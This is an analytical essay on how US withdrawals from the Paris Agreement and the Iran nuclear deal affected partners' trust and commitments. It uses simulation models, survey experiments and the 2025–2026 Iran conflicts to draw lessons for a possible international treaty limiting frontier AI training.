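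At the Antalya summit, the EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected a proposed "pact" because it lacked clear language on reducing fossil fuels or increasing finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Their publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries' interests. In both accounts, governments that had stayed in the Paris agreement blocked the pact. The EU insisted on stronger language on fossil fuels, although its largest members had announced no new money.

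### Two forecasts from 2017

Two articles published in the same month of 2017 tried to predict the effects of the American exit. In one, Pickering and colleagues compared it with the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. They expected less damage this time because renewable energy was cheaper, the American share of carbon dioxide emissions had fallen from 22 percent in 1997 to 14 percent in 2015, and the Paris agreement was already in force. But they thought its loose rules made it easy for countries to stay in while doing less, so reluctant countries were more likely to reduce their ambition and compliance than to leave.

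In *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2017) were more optimistic about pledges. They argued that governments set them for domestic reasons, such as cleaner air, energy security and new industries, which would remain whatever the United States did. They considered climate finance the serious weakness. They warned that American absence could eventually lead poorer countries to promise less by confirming their suspicion that rich countries were untrustworthy.

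| Forecast | After the first exit | After the second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries stay in (Pickering and colleagues) | Correct | Correct so far |
| Reluctant countries lower their ambition (Pickering and colleagues) | Mostly wrong, since total pledges had strengthened by 2021 | Plausible, but weaker pledges have several causes |
| Domestic interests keep pledges up (Urpelainen and Van de Graaf) | Correct | Partly correct, mainly for advanced economies |
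| Climate finance suffers most (Urpelainen and Van de Graaf) | Correct about the 2020 goal, but finance later recovered | Pledges have fallen sharply, with several causes |

Both articles were about the first withdrawal, so the last column applies their arguments more broadly than they did. The first column is also an imperfect test because the United States rejoined before the next full round of pledges. It is too early to judge the forecast about compliance because most of the early pledges set targets for 2030.

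Pickering's team was also right about how the United States could rejoin, including the earliest date a new president could apply and the 30-day wait before membership resumed. In a later summary for Climate Strategies, they doubted that an American plan for an international alliance to promote coal would weaken the UN talks as much as the Asia-Pacific Partnership. The Bush administration had set up that voluntary group as an alternative to Kyoto. The coal alliance does not appear to have become a serious rival.

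Partners may have less patience after a second exit. In 2017 they could treat Trump's election as an accident, but by 2025 American voters had returned him to office knowing his views, which Resources calls a "persistent credible commitment problem". His administration also proposed to withdraw the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which is the legal basis for federal rules on emissions. A future president could rejoin the agreement within months but might need years to rebuild those rules. After Trump won the 2024 election, the Biden administration submitted a pledge to cut emissions by 61 to 66 percent by 2035, but partners had little reason to expect the next government to honor it.

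### How withdrawal affects public opinion

Governments might also follow an American exit because their voters lose interest. Political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate tested this in the United States and Argentina, and summarize their results in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026).

Researchers ran an experiment with American respondents in early January 2025, before Trump's inauguration. Respondents read expert projections that the United States would probably leave the Paris Agreement, that it would probably stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. Those who expected withdrawal, especially Republicans, supported the agreement less. The researchers contacted some of the same people again between January 23 and February 27, after Trump had ordered the exit. Republicans' support for the agreement was 9.3 percentage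 points lower than before.

The experiment is better evidence of cause than the later comparison, because everyone in the second survey had lived through the same weeks of news. But both suggest that a president's supporters take an exit as a sign that the agreement was not worth having. Beliefs about climate change itself barely changed.

In Argentina, respondents read about a possible Argentine withdrawal, the American exit, or only background on the agreement. Reading about a possible Argentine withdrawal reduced support. News of the American exit slightly weakened concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement or for international law. Argentina was a likely country to follow the American example because its president, a Trump ally, also wanted to leave. The researchers conclude that a cascade of withdrawals is unlikely. That is a reasonable reading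 of public opinion, but a government can cut its climate budget without public demand.

In survey experiments in the United States and China, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) also found that telling people other countries were failing to keep their promises did not noticeably reduce their support for the agreement (*Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*). But separate experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States found that people were more willing to accept costly climate policies when other countries adopted them too. They thought joint action fairer and more effective. Voters may therefore want to stay in an agreement after a major country leaves, yet be less willing to pay for it. Pickering's team expected something similar of governments.

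Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reports experiments in which Americans supported emission controls much more if the country had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its targets are voluntary. This matters to partners because joining can build domestic support that makes an American promise more durable. Leaving seems to reduce that support among Republicans, so the next Republican president may face less political backlash for leaving again.

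### How far the comparison carries to AI

The Paris Agreement has held together partly because many countries benefit from cutting their emissions even when the United States does not cut its own. China and India want cleaner air and less imported fuel, and solar power is often the cheapest way to get both. In the game described earlier, such countries have little temptation to defect.

An agreement to limit AI training would offer fewer benefits of this kind and expose its members to greater danger. If the United States leaves the Paris Agreement, a country that keeps cutting emissions suffers slightly more warming and may lose some exports to American competitors. If the United States left an AI agreement, a country that kept its limits could face a rival with much stronger models for cyberattacks or weapons design. The "sucker's payoff", the outcome for a country that holds back alone,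 would be far worse, and partners would have much more reason to abandon their own limits.

Other governments would also have less time to respond if the agreement covered AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a country outside an agreement that acquires enough chips for the largest training run the members allow. That country could roughly catch up with the leading members once it had built a data center, which has taken the fastest builders so far only about four months. At that pace, a country could have built several such centers one after another in the 41 months between Trump's first announcement and the first exit from Paris. That delay reassured other governments about the climate, but an AI rival might see a similar delay as a long head start.

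The United States also plays a larger role in AI than in emissions. It produces about 11 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, so the remaining parties to the Paris Agreement can still influence most emissions. A limit on AI training that did not apply in the United States would leave out the most important developers. Finke assumes that members cannot shut down one another's AI development and concludes that their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations, but concern for its reputation did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement either time.

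The climate record is a better guide to weaker promises on AI, such as testing models before release. A government that wants safe models for its own hospitals and banks has reason to keep testing them whatever the United States does. But as with climate pledges, it might stay in the agreement and reaffirm it while spending less on testing.

Climate finance is the closest parallel for any deal in which the United States offers chips or access to models in return for restraint. Those benefits would arrive over many years, and a new president could stop them quickly. Many developing countries have made part of their climate pledges conditional on outside money, so they are committed to less if it does not come. A partner could likewise make its limits on AI conditional on the American benefits, as long as it can lift the limits as fast as the United States can withdraw the benefits.

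## A simulation of how withdrawal lowers other countries' pledges

During the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, Sælen, Hovi and colleagues built a simulation to compare a world in which the United States left with one in which it stayed (*How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, 2020). It is an agent-based model, in which many simulated decision-makers follow fixed rules and react to one another. The model rates the credibility of each country's promises from 0 to 1, so partners can discount a pledge they only partly believe.

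### How countries set their pledges

The model has 162 actors, counting the 28 countries then in the European Union as one. Each makes a new pledge every five years, expressed as a cut in percentage points of its own 2020 emissions. It starts from what it was willing to do at first, then adds something in response to the others:

*pledge* = *w* + *r* × (*promised* + *delivered*) / 2

- *w* is the country's initial willingness to cut emissions, which the researchers took from its first pledge under the agreement.
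- *r* is the reciprocity parameter, between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a country that sees the others' effort rise by one point raises its own pledge by half a point.
- *promised* is the sum of the other countries' new pledges, each multiplied by that country's credibility and its share of emissions.
- *delivered* is what the others have achieved according to the latest global stocktake, a collective assessment every five years, scaled down if countries don't fully trust it.

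Suppose a country with a fifth of the others' emissions pledges a cut of 10 points. At a credibility of 0.7, this adds 1.4 points to *promised*, which raises the pledge of a partner with *r* = 0.5 by 0.35 points. At a credibility of zero, it adds nothing. The effect on one partner is small, but every other partner also responds, and then they respond to each other's changes. The simulation repeats these adjustments until the pledges stop changing.

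### How credibility rises and falls

Countries in the model intend to keep their pledges but sometimes fail by accident. Each year, a country that has pledged a cut either delivers it in full or leaves its emissions unchanged. Every two years, a review checks two years of results and updates its credibility. The new figure is a weighted average of the country's old credibility and its verified compliance, with the compliance scaled by how much confidence partners have in the review:

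*c*<sub>new</sub> = *m* × *k* × (*y* / 2) + (1 − *m*) × *c*<sub>old</sub>

Here *y* is the number of years in which the country complied (0, 1 or 2), *k* is confidence in the review, and *m* is the weight on the newest evidence. Sælen and colleagues set *m* at 0.5 throughout.

Every country starts with zero credibility because nobody has verified anything yet. If *k* is 0.8 and a country always complies, its credibility rises to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 over the first three reviews. It then keeps approaching 0.8 but can't exceed it, because partners never entirely believe the reviewers.

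If a country at 0.7 misses its pledge in one of the two years, it drops to 0.55. If it misses in both, it drops to 0.35. Two clean reviews then bring it back to 0.69, and it needs a third to pass 0.7, so recovering from two missed years takes about six years of meeting its pledge.

The reviews also lag behind events. The first, in 2025, covers 2021 and 2022. A country that starts cutting emissions in 2025 gets no credit for it until 2029.

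### Three American scenarios

Sælen and colleagues compared a world without an American exit with two in which the United States left and later returned.

| Scenario | American cuts begin | First review that can raise American credibility |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | 2021 | 2025 |
| Exit for one presidential term | 2025 | 2029 |
| Exit for two terms in a row | 2031 | 2035 |

Most of the model's inputs cannot be observed, so the researchers tried a wide range of values. They used six values for a boost that all countries might add to their pledges in 2020, and eleven each for average compliance, average reciprocity, confidence in the review and confidence in the stocktake, which makes 87,846 combinations. They ran each combination with a high and a low reading of the first pledges, which were often vague, and with and without the agreement's principle that a new pledge must go beyond the last.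 With the three American scenarios, this gave 1,054,152 parameter settings.

The researchers then counted how many runs kept total emissions within the budget for 2°C of warming. The table uses the upper, more lenient estimate of that budget, 37 times the world's annual emissions from 2021 on. The last three rows give the lowest value in any successful run of the version in which countries never weaken a pledge.

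| | No exit | One-term exit | Two-term exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within the budget, pledges never weakened | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Runs within the budget, weakening allowed | 0.47% | 0.23% | 0.08% |
| Lowest average reciprocity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Lowest confidence in the review | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Smallest boost to pledges in 2020 | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |

The percentages are useful for comparing scenarios, but they are not probabilities of meeting the target, because nobody knows how likely each setting is. Some settings are absurd, such as those in which no country ever complies. A one-term exit roughly halves the number of successful runs, and a two-term exit cuts it by about four-fifths. Runs succeeded only with the low reading of the first pledges and average compliance of at least 80 percent.

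The last row shows that other countries would have to cut about one more percentage point in each five-year period to make up for an American absence of one term, and about two more for an absence of two terms. These are minimum conditions, so even then they would usually miss the target. The exact figures depend on the model's setup. Sælen (2020), in *Under what conditions will the paris process produce a cycle*, used the same kind of model and found that countries needed to add at least 4 percent of global emissions to their pledges in 2020.

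The model's generally pessimistic results look justified so far. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.6°C of warming by 2100 even if countries keep all their promises, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

### Why trust makes an exit more damaging

When the researchers set every input to the middle of its range, global emissions rose for the rest of the century, and the American exit made almost no difference because cooperation was already failing. In an optimistic setting, with a boost of 4 points in 2020 and the other inputs at 0.9, the exit did far more harm, and the harm grew over time. With reciprocity at its highest, global emissions could reach zero as early as 2080, but a two-term exit delayed that by about ten years, the same length as the delay in American cuts.

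For one optimistic scenario, Sælen and colleagues separate how much the American exit raises American emissions from how much it raises other countries' emissions. At first, the exit mainly raises American emissions. Other countries react later, because their pledges take effect only six to ten years after they make them, and reviews and stocktakes add further delay. From about 2040, the effect on other countries' emissions is larger.

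The UN Environment Programme estimates that the American withdrawal will add 0.1°C of warming. If that estimate leaves out other countries' reactions, and those countries are as responsive as in this scenario, it is considerably too low.

A stripped-down version of the model shows why trust has this effect. Suppose there are many small, identical countries that keep their pledges and make the same pledge in every round. Each one's pledge then settles at

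*w* / (1 − *r*(*c* + *s*) / 2)

where *c* is credibility and *s* is confidence in the stocktake. If countries with a share *e* of global emissions stay out for good, the others settle at a lower level:

*w* / (1 − (1 − *e*) × *r*(*c* + *s*) / 2)

The table uses *s* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.14, roughly the American share of emissions when the researchers were writing.

| Reciprocity | Credibility | Pledge if all take part | Pledge after the exit | Loss |
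|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.19*w* | 1.16*w* | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.82*w* | 1.63*w* | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.57*w* | 2.63*w* | 26% |

When one country leaves, countries that hardly respond to each other lose little, because they had gained little from each other's promises. The loss is larger among responsive countries that trust the reviews, because each had been raising its pledge in response to the others, and the exit makes every round of increases smaller.

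Even after the exit, the remaining countries in the last row pledge more than twice as much as the unresponsive countries in the first row did before it, so the result is not a reason for partners to trust less. But it does mean that good verification makes an agreement more dependent on its largest members staying in. If the United States accounted for half of the total, as it might in an agreement on AI training, the loss in the last row would rise from 26 to 56 percent.

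### Clubs that reward their members

The same research group also modeled agreements that rely less on goodwill. *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017) simulates 141 actors, some of which start a climate club and try to attract the rest. Members must spend at least 1 percent of their national income each year on cutting emissions. The founders can offer three rewards for joining: better access to members' markets, deeper emissions cuts of their own for each new member, or money. In the model, all members keep their promises, so an American refusal to join lowers participation but not trust.

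When clubs offered only market access, an American refusal to join under any terms reduced their coverage by an average of 5 percentage points of global emissions, compared with a United States that would join if it benefited. The average is below the American share of emissions because in some runs the United States would not have joined anyway. When members also offered deeper cuts in return for new members, the average loss was 12 points. The Paris model shows the same pattern, in which one member's absence causes a larger loss when members make their efforts conditional on each other.

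The effect was much larger for a few clubs. When market access was very generous, clubs founded by large emerging economies grew to cover all global emissions if the United States was willing to join, but attracted no other members if it was not. In a few other runs, India joined because the United States stayed out, which let China and the EU offer India the terms they would have offered the United States.

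Clubs were most resilient when they offered members money. The EU alone could build a club of 51 actors with 63 percent of global emissions by paying out $66 billion, and an American refusal to join made no difference. Sprinz and colleagues caution that such payments are politically harder than the other rewards, and the recent fall in climate finance supports that caution. They also find that clubs without the United States would rarely cover more than half of global emissions, and that losing it as a founder weakens a club more than losing it as an ordinary member. For an AI agreement, the equivalent of market access might be shared computing power, but only if members other than the United States had enough of it to offer.

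### What the Paris model leaves out

The most serious weakness, which Sælen and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has measured the inputs on which the results depend. They hoped that later data would allow a better estimate. Reciprocity is the most important of these inputs. In a prisoner's dilemma, one country's cuts would tempt others to relax, so an American exit might lead them to cut a little more. Sælen and colleagues excluded that possibility by never letting reciprocity fall below zero. Their countries are in an assurance game, in which each wants to do more if the others do.

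Surveys give this assumption some support. In a survey of 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States, those who thought other countries were making an effort were more supportive of climate policy at home, according to Scimex's *Seeing other countries making an effort on climate policy*. But people who already favor such policies may be more inclined to think other countries are making an effort. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) provides better evidence of cause because it used experiments, conducted in China and the United States. Learning that other countries had cut their emissions increased support for further action at home, but learning that others had increased their emissions did not necessarily make people want to do the same.

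If governments behave like these respondents, the model exaggerates the harm from an exit. Countries in the model lower their ambition as readily as they raise it, except in runs that forbid them from weakening a pledge. Good Authority also reported that Argentines reacted weakly to the second American exit, which suggests that bad news from abroad has limited influence on voters.

Other simplifications make the exit look less harmful than it may be. American emissions stay flat while the United States is out, whereas in 2025 they rose by 133 million tons, more than in any other country, according to ABC News. The next president always rejoins at once and restores Obama's level of ambition. The model may also overstate the harm, because it leaves out American states, cities and companies, many of which promised after Trump's first announcement to keep cutting emissions. The other countries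 in the model all submit pledges on time and mean to keep them, whereas Finke notes that many parties are widely thought to be violating some requirement of the agreement.

The researchers also did not simulate the actual sequence, in which the United States left, returned and left again. In their one-term scenario, American cuts begin in 2025, the year Trump returned to office. Their updating rule can still give a rough idea of the result. Suppose that confidence in the review is 0.8. Suppose also that the United States met its pledges every year from 2021 to 2024 (a generous assumption), meets none from 2025 to 2028, and then keeps them again under a new president.

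| Review | Years it covers | American credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2021 and 2022 | 0.40 |
| 2027 | 2023 and 2024 | 0.60 |
| 2029 | 2025 and 2026 | 0.30 |
| 2031 | 2027 and 2028 | 0.15 |
| 2033 | 2029 and 2030 | 0.48 |

Under this rule, American credibility would peak in 2027, a year after the second exit took effect. Real partners would stop believing an American pledge without waiting for a review. The model has no equivalent of the reversal risk *q* in the repeated game, so its countries never discount a promise because of an upcoming election. They also treat a country that has left twice the same as any other country with the same score.

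The delay matters more after a return. If a president took office in January 2029 and started cutting emissions immediately, the cuts would not count in the reviews until 2033, after that term had ended.

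## The Iran nuclear deal and the demand for guarantees

When the United States left the Paris Agreement, other countries could keep cutting emissions and still get cleaner air and cheaper power. Iran, by contrast, had accepted limits that inspectors could check under the 2015 nuclear deal mainly so that the United States would lift sanctions, and those sanctions returned within months of the American exit. When the next president offered to rejoin, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again.

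### What each side gave

Iran, the United States, Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the EU announced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on July 14, 2015, according to ECFR's *The Iran nuclear deal*. Its central limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. Iran promised:

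- to enrich no higher than 3.67 percent until 2031
- to hold no more than 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium until 2031
- to install no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main plant in Natanz for ten years
- to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect every stage of its program, including uranium mines

These limits lengthened Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from a few weeks to more than a year. In return, the UN and the EU lifted their nuclear sanctions, and the United States stopped penalizing foreign companies for trading with Iran. Most American companies still could not do business there.

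The deal's remedies favored the Western side. As Nasser Hadian, a political scientist at the University of Tehran, explains in *Iran's Priorities at Nuclear Talks*, a state that accused Iran of a serious breach could start a 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions. Only a new Security Council resolution could stop the countdown, and any permanent member could veto it. Iran could punish an American breach only by ceasing to observe the limits it had accepted. It could do that fairly quickly, because the deal let it store most of its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. Whether or not Iran planned it that way, most of its concessions were reversible, which is what a state should prefer when it worries that its partner may back out.

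### A political commitment

In a November 2015 letter to Congress, published by Lawfare, the State Department said that the deal consisted of political commitments, that it was not a treaty or an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. The deal had no notice period, so a president could leave at once.

The law paper *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that the way President Obama made the deal contributed to the American withdrawal. He did not seek the Senate's consent, arrange in advance for Congress to approve the deal or even observe the formalities of an executive agreement. But the Senate would not have consented to a treaty. That would have required 67 of the 100 senators, and in September 2015, 58 voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal. Senate consent also did not keep the United States in the UN climate convention. A more formal agreement might have given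 Iran some months of warning before the withdrawal, which would have helped companies with contracts there.

Iran had been warned of the risk in March 2015, when 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to its leaders pointing out that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". That August, the Carnegie Endowment (2015) predicted that political opposition in both the United States and Iran would cause trouble for the deal.

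Even while Obama was keeping the American promise, banks and other companies doubted that the deal would last. Their doubts were part of the reason sanctions relief disappointed Iran in 2016, although weaknesses in Iran's economy also put them off, according to Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Six* (2022). In the earlier model of a promise, the yearly benefit *b* stays the same until a reversal. When the benefit depends on private investment, fear of a reversal also lowers *b* before any reversal happens. A country that hoped to attract data centers in return for accepting limits on AI would have the same problem.

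### Why the United States left

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018. Iran was complying at the time, as the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, notes. By early 2017 the International Atomic Energy Agency had verified six times that Iran was meeting its obligations, according to a status report by Crisis Group, a research organization that works to prevent wars. Iran had slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a reactor material, twice in 2016 and corrected this by sending some abroad.

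The administration objected mainly to the terms. The deal's limits would expire, some of them early. A Bipartisan Policy Center analysis noted that certain restrictions on centrifuge research would last only eight years, though an April 2015 outline had promised at least ten. The deal did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. Trump also cited documents that Israeli agents had taken from an Iranian archive in 2018, which he said proved that Iran had lied about its past work on weapons.

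These criticisms were serious, especially the one about expiry, because Iran could eventually have built a large enrichment program without breaking any promise. But apart from the archive, the critics had known all of this in 2015, and Trump had campaigned against the deal. The exit therefore shows that even if a partner complies with an agreement, the United States may leave it when a new president dislikes the terms.

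### Iran's response, step by step

Iran kept to the limits for another year while the European parties tried to preserve some of Iran's benefits from the deal. They failed because European companies cared more about access to the American market than about trade with Iran. The EU's trade with Iran fell from more than €20 billion in 2017 to €5 billion in 2019, and a special European payment channel handled almost no business. Iran's oil exports dropped from about 2.5 million barrels a day before the sanctions to roughly 400,000 in 2020. All the other governments had stayed in the deal, but they could not make up for the benefits Iran lost when the United States left.

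In May 2019 Iran began to exceed its limits in stages, calling the steps "remedial" and "reversible".

| Date | Highest enrichment level | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to June 2019 | 3.67 percent | The deal took effect; the United States left in May 2018 |
| July 2019 | About 4.5 percent | European efforts to make up for American sanctions had failed |
| January 2021 | 20 percent | Someone, allegedly Israel, killed a leading nuclear scientist, and Iran's parliament ordered an expansion |
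| April 2021 | 60 percent | An explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed thousands of centrifuges at Natanz |

The later enrichment steps were much more dangerous than they look as percentages, because reaching 20 percent takes nearly 90 percent of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and reaching 60 percent takes 99 percent. In February 2021 Iran also stopped allowing the IAEA's snap inspections. By that November it held 2,490 kilograms of enriched uranium, about twelve times the deal's limit, though only 17.7 kilograms of it was at 60 percent.

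Attacks that Iran attributed to Israel also contributed to its nuclear escalation. Iran made its two largest jumps in uranium enrichment after such attacks, the second while the Biden administration was negotiating a return to the deal. But the American exit had removed Iran's main reason for restraint, so escalating after each later provocation met less resistance in Tehran.

### The demand for a guarantee

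Talks on restoring the deal began in Vienna in April 2021. In Bloomberg's *Iran Says It Needs Guarantee U.S. Won’t Quit Nuclear Deal Again*, Iran's lead negotiator, Abbas Araghchi, said a return would be impossible without assurance against another U.S. exit and new sanctions. A senior State Department official had already told reporters in April that "there is no such thing as a guarantee". He called the deal a political understanding that every participant had a sovereign right to leave. At another briefing in December 2021, the State Department said Biden would keep to the deal as long as Iran did.

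Iran wanted protection that would last beyond January 2025. One of its negotiators said that nobody would invest in the country without it. Another official argued that sanctions relief would do more harm than steady sanctions if a Republican president might soon cancel it, because businesses had already adjusted to the sanctions. Crisis Group's *Is Restoring the Iran Nuclear Deal Still Possible?* (2022) cites an economist who disagreed, estimating that even relief lasting only until 2025 would raise growth and lower inflation and unemployment.

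Crisis Group suspects that Iran's leaders feared the political damage from a second American exit more than the financial damage. Their new conservative government had mocked its predecessor as naive for trusting Washington, and it would have been open to the same charge if the United States had left again. A partner may therefore refuse a promise that is worth having on average, because its leaders would suffer serious political damage at home if the promise failed.

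By March 2022 negotiators had a nearly final text. Then Russia, under new sanctions for invading Ukraine, demanded protection for its trade with Iran, and the talks lost momentum. When the EU offered a compromise in August, Iran's foreign minister asked for "stronger guarantees", as DW reported. The parties also still disagreed about the IAEA's investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites and the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as terrorists. Some American officials doubted that Iran's leaders had even agreed among themselves to return to the deal. The lack of a guarantee was a major obstacle, but the talks might have failed even if Iran had received one.

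### Substitutes for a guarantee

Negotiators and outside experts proposed several weaker protections. None solved the problem.

| Proposal | How it would help Iran | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A written promise by Biden | Commit him to stay and urge successors to do the same | It would mean nothing to a president who opposed the deal |
| Senate ratification | Give the deal more legal weight | Nowhere near enough votes, and a president could still leave |
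| "Comfort letters" from the US Treasury | Assure named banks and firms that their trade was legal | Valid only while a Democratic administration was in office |
| Three years for companies to wind down business after an exit | Keep trade going after a reversal | The United States would not wait that long to punish an Iranian attack on its troops |
| Surplus uranium held in Russia | Return it to Iran if the United States left | It would rebuild Iran's stockpile in a crisis |
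| Surplus uranium and centrifuges kept in Iran under IAEA seal | Let Iran break the seals if the United States left | A much shorter breakout time from the start |
| One or two years' notice of exit, and compensation for a breach | Give warning and make leaving costly | Meant for a follow-on deal, which Iran refused to discuss |

Of the guarantees Iran demanded, the wind-down period came closest to agreement. The usual period was 90 to 180 days, and by mid-2022 the United States had accepted something longer, though not three years. The earlier model shows why Iran cared about the wind-down. A promise made two years before an inauguration, with a 40 percent risk of reversal at each inauguration and a yearly discount factor of 0.95, is worth about 5.9*b* without a wind-down. If full benefits continued for three years after a reversal, it would be worth about 7.9*b*, a third more. But a new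 president could also cancel the wind-down, since only the old president's officials had promised it.

Hadian preferred the sealed equipment because it did not depend on any American's word. A future president would know that leaving the deal could put Iran close to a bomb within weeks. But Washington found the arrangement unattractive because Iran could also break the seals when the United States had done nothing wrong. An agreement that let China keep surplus AI chips in sealed storage would involve the same tradeoff. China could unseal the chips if the United States withdrew, but the faster it could do so, the less its restraint would be worth to the United States.

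Hossein Shariatmadari, a hardline newspaper editor close to Iran's supreme leader, wanted an even stronger threat. In Iran International's *Khamenei Representative Questions Value Of Any US Guarantees* (2022), he argued that the only real guarantee would be a right to quit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if the United States abandoned the deal.

One American official told Crisis Group that the deal had always contained a guarantee, because each side could restore its pressure on the other after a breach, and that recent years had proved this worked. The official accurately described the punishment in a repeated game, but the threat of it did not stop Trump from leaving the deal, and both countries ended up worse off than they had been under it.

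### From the 2025 strikes to the 2026 war

EU-led talks ended without an agreement in September 2024, according to *Nuclear Agreement*, a summary by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Trump returned to office in January 2025, as Iran had feared, and revived his pressure campaign while opening his own talks with Iran. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, two days before a planned round of those talks. Nine days later, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. At the time, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

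Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites. On August 28 Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day countdown to restoring UN sanctions, which returned at the end of September. Iran thus lost the deal's last international benefit for breaching limits it had kept until after the United States withdrew.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. A ceasefire followed on April 8 and a memorandum of understanding on June 18, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). The draft that American officials read to reporters required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions, but not to end them permanently (AP's *US and Iran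 sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). A president can stop renewing a waiver, so Iran again accepted a promise that was easy to reverse.

Within days, the two sides disagreed about what they had promised. Vice President Vance said inspectors would return, but Iran's Foreign Ministry said it would cooperate only under its existing obligations and domestic law. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran said it had already received some sanctions relief and frozen money, while the United States tied the money to future Iranian steps. The 60 days set aside for a final agreement ran out on August 17.

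Guarantees soon came up again, this time on both sides. Trump said Iran would have to guarantee it would never have a nuclear weapon, according to Radio Farda, an American-funded Persian broadcaster. At the end of September the Russian outlet Vesti, citing a source of Al Arabiya's, reported that indirect talks had reached guarantees and who should act first.

American policy changed quickly again in November. On November 9, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described Trump's clearest signal yet in favor of diplomacy. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that three days later Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance, who had just proposed direct talks in a letter to Tehran, to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. Iran had done little to encourage the offer, since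 Araghchi, now foreign minister, had seen no need to meet the Americans at that stage.

Inspectors now know much less than they did in 2018. In a November report, the IAEA noted regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where Iran is believed to keep its most enriched uranium, and asked to count the material as soon as possible. In early December, Araghchi said Iran did not trust the United States but was still willing to negotiate. He said Washington could earn Iran's trust by meeting seven Iranian demands or by first taking smaller steps to build confidence. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the strait remained closed and promised to break an American naval blockade, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

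Nobody can show that the 2018 exit caused these wars. Israel had opposed the deal from the beginning, and Iran chose to enrich to 60 percent. But the 3.67 percent cap on enrichment would have applied until 2031, and if Iran had still been complying in 2025, it would not have had the stockpile that made an attack seem urgent.

### Two treaties with Russia

Russia reacted much more mildly to the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement that limited defenses against long-range missiles. George W. Bush wanted such defenses against countries like North Korea and Iran. President Vladimir Putin called the exit a mistake. It took effect on June 13, 2002, after six months' notice, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty banning land-based missiles with several warheads.

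Russia lost little by this, since START II had never entered into force. It would probably have kept those missiles anyway, because putting several warheads on each was the cheapest way to match the United States on a shrinking budget. Putin had also signed a new treaty with Bush to cut deployed warheads three weeks before the American exit took effect. In 2018 he presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater drone and a maneuvering glider as answers to that exit. Soviet engineers had begun work on such gliders in the 1980s, but without American missile defenses Russia would have had less reason to finish one.

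New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026, after the single extension its terms allowed. It had capped deployed warheads at 1,550 on each side. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, which ended data exchanges and any prospect of renewed inspections, but said it would respect the caps. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement before the treaty expired. Days afterward, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Russia had little to gain from an arms race while it was paying for a war, so this restraint is weak evidence of trust. The United States also did not withdraw from New START,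 and Russia had done more to weaken it.

### Do exits teach other rivals not to bargain?

The timing of North Korea's actions does not support a strong version of critics' warning that the 2018 exit would convince it that a deal with Washington was worthless. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and first tested a bomb in 2006, long before the Iran deal existed. Five weeks after Trump left that deal, Kim Jong Un met him in Singapore. In February 2019 Kim offered to dismantle North Korea's main nuclear complex in exchange for relief from the most important UN sanctions.

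A weaker version could still be true. Kim did not offer to give up his existing weapons, which is consistent with heavily discounting American promises but also with being determined to keep nuclear weapons. North Korea also had its own history with Washington, including a 1994 agreement with the Clinton administration that collapsed under Bush in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

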